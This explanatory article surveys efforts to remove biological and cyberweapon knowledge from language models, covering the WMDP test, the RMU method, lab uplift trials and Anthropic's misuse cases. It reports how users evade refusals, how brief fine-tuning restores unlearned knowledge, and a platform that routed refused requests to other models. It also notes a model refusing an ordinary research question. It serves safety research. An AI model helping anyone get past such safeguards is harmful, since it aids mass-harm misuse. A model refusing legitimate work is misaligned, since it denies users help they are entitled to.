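# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models: why misuse researchers value it and others doubt it

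## What it means to remove hazardous knowledge from an AI model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person cause mass harm. Removing hazardous knowledge means changing a model, or the way its developer trains it, so that it does not hold such information. The main worries are biological weapons and cyberattacks. When researchers start from a finished model, they call the work machine unlearning, or unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the durable removal of dangerous knowledge among the priorities for biological and chemical security. Safety researchers still disagree about what removal is worth, partly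 because people use the word "remove" for several quite different things.

### Weights, training and access

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, arithmetic, the plots of novels and a good deal of microbiology, all mixed together in the same numbers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can pick out one fact and delete it like an entry in a database.

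A model is first pretrained on a huge body of text, from which it acquires most of its knowledge. It can then be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and also for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Pretraining takes far more computing than fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain (a GPU is the specialised chip that does the computing). Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, made it stop reciting the Harry Potter novels with about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning. Many people can therefore afford to fine-tune a strong model that few organisations could afford to pretrain.

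Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and fine-tune it. They can also easily switch off external safeguards such as content filters, and nobody can recall copies that have spread. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. The safeguards that matter after an open-weight model's release are those built into its weights, which explains much of the interest in removing hazardous knowledge.

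### Never learned, lost, hidden, refused

The distinctions are easier to see with a harmless fact, such as that Harry Potter's two best friends are Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. A model "knows" this if some procedure can extract it from the model's weights. Asking a plain question is only one such procedure, and a model can fail to answer it for four reasons.

A model may never have learned a fact because the relevant text was missing from its pretraining data. *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, a 2025 paper on knowledge that survives unlearning, uses ICLM-7B as its example of real ignorance because that model's pretraining data did not include the books. The paper calls it the "retained model". But a model can learn a fact without seeing a particular text, so one that never saw the novels could still pick up Ron and Hermione from film reviews. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about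 Spiderman. Even if a developer deleted every copyrighted image of the character from the training data, the model might still produce something that looks like him, because these models generalise beyond what they have seen.

Alternatively, the model may have lost the fact, because someone changed its weights so that no procedure can recover it. This is what most people imagine when they hear "unlearning". Researchers judge unlearning against a model retrained from scratch without the offending text, but that is a new model and requires repeating pretraining in full. Eldan and Russinovich tried to imitate the result with much less computation. For each word in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model that had never been trained on them would have predicted. They drew up a dictionary of about 1,500 telling expressions with generic substitutes ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), noted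 how the model continued the altered text, and combined this with a comparison against a copy they had trained further on the books. Then they fine-tuned the original model towards the resulting predictions. Before the change, it named Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends. Afterwards, it answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on general tests barely moved; on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.560.

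But *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the knowledge in the same altered model was hidden rather than lost. It was still in the weights but absent from the model's ordinary output. On the measure that Eldan and Russinovich had used, which rates how well a model continues Harry Potter passages, the altered model scored 77% below the original. On trivia questions about the books the gap mostly disappeared, and on short-answer questions the altered model did better than the original. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states rather than its words. For easy questions, the probes found the right answer as accurately in the altered model as in the original. Finally, they fine-tuned the altered model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, and its score for continuing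 passages came close to the original model's. This last result is the weakest of the three as evidence of hiding, because training on a tenth of the books also reteaches some of their content, which the trivia and probe tests don't do.

Fine-tuning may hide knowledge without removing it because it mainly changes what happens in a model's later layers, which are closest to the choice of the next word. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal states before and after unlearning, on the same inputs in five languages. The states stay almost identical through the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger shift for Chinese, and diverge sharply only near the end. This evidence is indirect, since it shows that the early layers changed little but not that they hold the sensitive fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) analyzes the idea mathematically. It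 sets an upper limit on how much of the sensitive content, here the names of the two friends, can show in the model's output, and a lower limit on how much remains in the internal states. Making the final stage insensitive to that content can push the output limit close to zero, but the limit for the internal states depends only on the earlier layers and stays above zero whatever the final stage does.

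The last possibility is refusal, in which the model still holds the fact in usable form but its training makes it answer that it cannot discuss Harry Potter. Users can see a refusal, but a hidden fact looks the same from outside as a lost one. One successful extraction proves that knowledge was merely hidden, whereas a claim that it is gone can rest only on failed attempts to extract it. Cooper and colleagues distinguish more coarsely between removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its output, and they observe that "unlearning" has come to mean both.

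### From deleting personal data to deleting dangerous knowledge

Research on removing data from trained models began with privacy. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has given people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Many researchers think it also applies to models trained on that data, though this is disputed. Retraining a model after every deletion request would be impractical, so researchers looked for easier ways to remove one person's influence. A public competition in 2023 was still about privacy, and entrants had to make a model that guesses ages from photographs of faces forget certain photographs. Eldan and Russinovich, at Microsoft, worked on the problem that year mainly because of copyright.

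In December 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT gave an early statement of the safety aim in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023). He argued that safety training leaves harmful abilities inside a model, where a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring them back. He proposed that models in high-stakes settings should know little beyond what their task requires. Developers can keep a model from acquiring or retaining anything outside its intended use, or they can make it unlearn a particular dangerous subject. His example was a model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism. It should fail a test on making novel pathogens, even when the questions are in a rarely used language, the user tries trick prompts, or someone has fine-tuned it on a small amount of related biology. It should still pass a high-school biology exam.

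A commenter on the post pointed out that the older research would not simply carry over. A privacy request concerns particular records, but dangerous knowledge may come from combining many textbooks that are each harmless, so there may be no hazardous record to delete.

In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* presented WMDP, a public test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and a removal method, the forerunner of what is now called RMU. The center described removal as a further layer of defence against misuse, behind refusal training. In January 2025, Barez, Fu and colleagues reviewed the use of removal for safety in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and still judged privacy the most viable application. They gave much the same reason as the commenter, that removing private information involves identifiable data points rather than broad abilities.

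### Two dangers and three positions

This debate involves two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for bad ends, and it can happen even when the model is perfectly obedient. Misalignment is a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

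That definition depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do and how well it does it under given conditions, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a very persuasive lie but hardly ever write one. Knowledge contributes to capability, so removing it affects what a model can do, and could affect what the model tends to do only indirectly. "Goals" is also a loose word here. The Singapore Consensus concedes that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and that alignment research in practice deals with behaviour.

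Researchers whose main fear is misuse value removal highly because refusals leave hazardous knowledge in the model, where a user who gets past them can still obtain it. If the model has really lost the knowledge, or never had it, a user who gets past its safeguards still can't extract it. With an open-weight model, this difference may decide whether any safeguard survives release, because users can strip out refusals by fine-tuning.

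Others worry most about a model's goals and consider removal irrelevant to that problem. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing selected pieces of knowledge cannot reliably correct them. On this view, a model with bad goals would keep them after losing its knowledge of virology, and would still have many other abilities it could use to pursue them.

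A more practical objection is that removal is too easily undone to matter. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resistant to misuse. Critics argue that if a knowledgeable attacker can restore the removed knowledge in an afternoon, removal mostly hinders people who were never much of a threat. Deeb and Roger (2024) ask whether current methods remove any information at all in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

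Some researchers hold views on both sides of this divide. Casper's 2023 post recommended removal against both misuse and misalignment. Roger has argued that a model with bad goals would be easier to control if it lacked certain knowledge, but his experiments with Deeb count against the existing methods. Barez and colleagues, despite their doubts about correcting values, suggest that unlearning might usefully remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train and test it, which a misaligned model could exploit. The builders of removal methods have also acknowledged failures. In the newsletter that introduced its method, the Center for AI Safety said that fine-tuning could bring the hazardous knowledge back and that the method therefore did not reduce the risks from models whose weights are public. Casper co-authored the tests that found knowledge of Harry Potter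 still in the altered model, as well as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which the team turned to keeping dangerous text out of pretraining.

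## Why researchers who fear misuse want the knowledge gone

The misuse argument depends on a sequence of events. Someone who wants to cause mass harm but lacks the know-how asks an AI model for it, gets past the model's safeguards, receives correct help, and manages to act on it. A model contributes to an attack only if every step happens, so reliably preventing any one of them stops models from contributing this way, though it doesn't stop attacks made without a model. The sequence is clearest in biology. In cyberattacks, a model can do much of the work itself, which shortens the last step.

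The probability of harm from misuse of a model is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: that someone intends harm, that they need a model and ask one, that they get past the safeguards, that the help they receive is correct, and that they can carry out the harm. Refusal training lowers the chance that they get past the safeguards, while removal lowers the chance that the help is correct, because a model without the knowledge can only guess or leave gaps.

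Both sides of the debate treat the risk of misuse as several factors multiplied together. Reducing one factor to zero reduces the whole risk to zero, but this gains little if another factor is already close to zero. Many sceptics of the misuse argument claim that another factor is. They say, for example, that almost nobody who wants a biological weapon could do the laboratory work, whatever information a model gave them.

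### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. It has to work for every wording, language and pretext a user might try, but the user needs only one that works. If a model answers one disguised dangerous request in a thousand, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. People learn from failed attempts, which raises the odds, but a company that monitors its service may close the account long before the thousandth try, which lowers them.

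If hazardous knowledge is really removed, safety does not depend on the model judging each request correctly. That advantage is lost if a method only hides the knowledge, as Lynch and colleagues found in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, because an attacker then needs only one procedure that brings it out.

Removal also doesn't depend on knowing who is asking. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can send the same question, and a refusal works only if the model or its filters can tell them apart. Removal denies the answer to both, which makes it harder to get around by deception but can also hinder honest work.

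Existing safeguards let through a good deal of dual-use information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting such information from models despite the safeguards. The figure is self-reported, and much dual-use information is harmless in most hands, so the result does not measure how easily people obtain the most dangerous material.

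Safeguards also block some legitimate questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test using an ordinary research question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. An expert in the subject scored two of those answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question and one judge are not enough to rank the models, but the test illustrates why refusals in a single closed model may protect little, because a refused user can ask another model.

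### Does a model's help make a difference?

Removing the knowledge prevents misuse only if a model's correct answers get a novice further than a search engine does. In tests done at a computer, the help looks large. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had used only the internet. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help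 the models could give.

Unlike the evidence above, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment, run at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned them to two groups and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, including YouTube and scientific databases, but no AI. The 77 in the other could use the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

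The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested whether the models' help was correct and whether a novice could act on it, but not whether a novice could get past safeguards.

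The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The success rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary of the trial.

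| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring quantities of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Only nine people did, so one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. By the researchers' own calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the fact, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task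 by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

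According to the METR commentary by one of the trial's senior authors, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk. It also gives reasons for caution. The trial covered only novice attackers, not teams of experts working on something new. Novices may also need more time to learn to use the models well; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could attempt the steps separately, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could run the whole process on their own.

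The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts for a future repeat of the trial in which AI had a bigger effect, multiplying success by five. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the likelihood would rise less than success if novices with chatbots are only one source of such outbreaks and still face the other steps needed to cause one.

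### Where the novices went wrong

DNA assembly was the only task in which the AI group did worse. Of the 77 people in that group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to finish. At first, this seemed to show that most people knew what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that many of the 56 people had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 chose the right pieces, and 29 of those also chose a method that could work. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

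Of the 65 people in the AI group who did not finish the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 made a wrong choice on a question they could have settled at a computer, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice on those questions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the disappointing result, and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

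Their 41% is an upper limit, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows whether the people with the wrong plan would have managed the bench work with the right one. Another reason to expect a lower figure is that the 29 who reached a workable plan may have been more careful or able, in which case the others would probably have done worse in the laboratory too. The internet group, which had no model to advise or mislead it, finished this task about as often as the AI group, at 18%. The reanalysis explains why the models of 2025 added so little, but only a new trial could measure the effect of better models.

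The episode fits the case for removal. The models had no safeguards, but the help they gave was unreliable, and people who used them did no better than people who used a search engine. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge hopes for roughly the same result when an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because the models failed at comparing DNA sequences and picking the ones that fit, which is closer to reasoning than to recalling a fact. Deleting dangerous facts might leave that ability in place.

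The advice has since improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask. SecureBio also found, in pre-release testing, that one new model outperformed every expert on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test.

*BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests whether models can design a complete DNA assembly experiment. It reports that the leading models handle many of the individual operations but do not reliably combine them into a design that someone could execute. Many failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch. A person with some training could therefore find such a plan useful, while a novice might not see what was wrong with it.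 This suggests that current models may give the most uplift to people with substantial laboratory experience, whom the Active Site trial deliberately excluded.

### Public facts and practised hands

One objection to removal is that the facts are already public. Language models learned their biology from textbooks, papers and websites, and a determined person can read the same sources. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since five people with no AI and almost no experience completed the core tasks using only what they found online.

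The usual reply is that a fact can be public and still be hard to find, recognise and apply. The Scale AI and SecureBio study supports this, because novices without models could use the whole internet and were still about a quarter as accurate as those with models. In one task, the researchers even gave the novices the published paper that the problem was based on. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that this probably shrank the measured benefit of a model, since finding the right paper is part of what a model can do for someone. On this view, removal takes away a model's ability to find the right source, explain it and answer follow-up questions. How much harm that prevents depends on how much of the work consists of finding and understanding information, which the trial suggests is a substantial part but not all of it.

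The other objection is that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship rather than reading. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and a feel for when something is off. On this account, a model could know everything in the literature and still leave a novice stuck. The popularity of YouTube among the participants supports this view, because a video can show what a description cannot. So does a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It found that professional researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

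Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their colleagues at SecureBio rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure in the right order and spotting common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it, so security professionals rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in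 biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering living systems each year.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Olvera points out, students usually have teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. Hong and colleagues had expected growing human cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it alone within eight weeks. Producing the virus was harder, and 12% succeeded. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the easier skills but doesn't settle the dispute over the harder ones.

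Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the intended result. The model made mistakes in the robot's programming language but corrected them once it saw the error messages. The procedure was routine and the researchers had already set up the equipment, so the result is weak evidence about harder work or about someone without a laboratory.

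The two objections conflict. If laboratory skills are easy to learn from public sources, as Jia and colleagues hold, a novice needs a model less, and removing the knowledge does less good. If the skills are hard because they depend on an expert's judgment, a model that can supply some of that judgment is more useful to an attacker, and removing the knowledge does more good. Removal matters most between these extremes, for knowledge that someone could write down but that a novice would struggle to find or apply, such as what usually goes wrong in a procedure and how to fix it. Removal can't address skills learned only through physical practice, but a text model couldn't have taught those anyway.

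### What Anthropic saw on its own service

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described real-world activity that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before.

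In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The company traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In the second, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the sensitive parts, so the researcher used weak models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour for a customer of another reseller. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. The classifier largely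 allowed these by design, because it targets known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack helped by Claude. It argues that they show state-linked researchers it regards as a concern doing significant dual-use work and routinely evading its controls to use its models. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic sells the model, runs the safeguards and withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check much of its account.

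Anthropic's cases fit the first two links in the chain from knowledge to harm poorly, because nobody has established intent and the users did not lack know-how. They were trained scientists, some with access to dangerous samples, who used Claude to plan, analyse and write faster. Most public worry is about people without that expertise. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's cases do not show that happening, and the company's methods would in any case miss anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

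Anthropic is also less confident about its current models than about those the trial tested. Its 2025 evaluations showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could help a skilled person with dangerous research, but it says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. For its most capable models, it restricts sensitive biology to users whose identity and institution it has verified, which is an alternative to removing the knowledge.

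The chikungunya case also shows a limit that removal shares with refusal. The platform's operators responded to Claude's refusals by building a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models from other developers, and they regained access to Claude within days of a ban. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from Claude, those questions would still have gone to the other models, so removal would have made a difference only if their developers had done it too.

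## How knowledge is removed from a finished model

To remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, a developer needs a test that measures that knowledge and a method of changing the weights that lowers the score without ruining the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied both, in a test called WMDP and a method called RMU. Researchers still use them as the usual points of comparison.

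### A test that stands in for dangerous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers began with the steps of an attack and asked what an attacker would need to know at each step. The steps of a cyberattack, for example, run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine without being noticed. Most of the cybersecurity questions concern finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it, because this stage usually takes the most skill.

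The questions test knowledge close to the dangerous facts, such as an earlier step in the same line of research or one component of a larger weapon, because publishing those facts themselves would help attackers. Li and colleagues reason that a model probably lacks the dangerous knowledge if it cannot answer these questions. But a model that answers well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

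The team also removed any questions that experts considered sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check the collection against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, got about the same share right on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Removing the milder knowledge therefore seems to remove the more dangerous knowledge too, at least when both are tested with exam questions.

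Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry part. They considered it useful for measuring hazards but were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would improve safety enough to outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

A well-known weakness of the test is that people can do well on it without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for blind guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42% and reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. In the same experiments, a small model answered 172 biology questions correctly whatever the order of the options, including 39 that it could answer this way without seeing the question. Some cybersecurity answers are also easy to guess from the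 wording. One question in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) asks what the "max_len" setting of a software-testing tool does, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

O'Brien and colleagues responded by dropping every biology question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. In another version, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Many papers still report scores on the original questions.

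### Running training backwards

The simplest way to make a model unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to predict the text's words. This lowers the model's score on the forget set, the material it is meant to forget, but usually severely damages its other abilities too.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For each word, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. The loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, so an algorithm that raises it has no natural stopping point.

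Ordinary training also slows down by itself. For each word, the push on the model's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so the push shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1. In gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the push stays near full strength even after the model has stopped producing the word. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the result "catastrophic collapse," in which the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and the quality of the forgetting improves only briefly before it falls too. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that gradient ascent lowers the probability of particular words without controlling what replaces them, so the model may start producing gibberish.

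*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a test in which gradient ascent cut a model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 63.6% to 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. But the model also lost nearly all the general knowledge tested by MMLU, the usual exam for this, which covers 57 subjects. Its accuracy there fell from 57.7% to 26.9%.

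One fix, gradient difference, also trains the model normally on a retain set, so that it relearns harmless text while it forgets the rest. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push to forget a passage as the model's probability for it falls below the original model's. With the adjustable setting β at 1, the push is as strong as gradient ascent's at the start, 0.18 times as strong once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 times as strong at a hundredth.

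Yang and colleagues compared gradient difference and NPO on Zephyr-7B, which initially scored 64.6% on WMDP biology and 58.5% on MMLU. Gradient difference lowered the biology score to 27.4% and the MMLU score to 44.4%. NPO lowered them to 26.5% and 50.1%, so it did less damage to general knowledge, but the MMLU score still fell by more than eight points.

### RMU, step by step

Gradient ascent and its repairs target the words a model produces, while Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every piece of text and passes to the next. RMU aims to scramble these numbers when the text is hazardous and leave them unchanged otherwise.

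The developer chooses a fairly early layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The algorithm then draws a random direction u, a list of numbers whose length as an arrow is 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. For each word of the forget set, it computes the forget loss

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the layer's current activation and c is a number that sets how long the target arrow should be. The double bars mean the length of the difference, so the loss is the squared distance between the activation and the target.

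Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (1, 2), u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6. The target c·u is (3.6, 4.8). The differences between h and the target are −2.6 and −2.8, and the forget loss is the sum of their squares, 6.76 + 7.84 = 14.6. Training changes the weights so that h moves towards the target. Halfway there, at (2.3, 3.4), the loss is 3.65.

Training on the forget loss alone could scramble the activations for every text. RMU therefore adds a retain loss, which measures how far the activations on harmless text have moved from those of the frozen copy, and multiplies it by a number α. If the activations on retain text have drifted by (0.1, −0.1), the squared distance is 0.02, and with α = 100 the retain term is 2. The total loss in the example is then 16.6, of which 14.6 is the forget loss. With α = 1,200, the value that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B,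 the same drift would make the retain term 24, which is larger than the forget loss. A larger α preserves more general knowledge but makes forgetting harder.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it. The biology forget set consisted of research papers, including those the question writers had drawn on, and the cybersecurity set came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The team did not train on the test questions themselves. They had prepared retain texts on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a general collection with quite different content. Retain texts close to the hazardous subject risked teaching back what the forget loss was removing.

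An earlier version steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction. Further tests showed that the improvement came from making the activations longer, and that the particular direction did not matter.

These are the 2024 results that Li and colleagues reported, as percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
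|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed most of the knowledge that WMDP measures and lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving biology accuracy between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowering MMLU scores by 7 to 17 points. RMU also reduced Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, only slightly, from 7.33 to 7.10.

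RMU causes heavy losses in neighbouring subjects, but these barely change the average MMLU score because it covers 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell by only five points in college biology, but in introductory virology it dropped to the level of guessing, and all three models lost at least 20 points in computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much.

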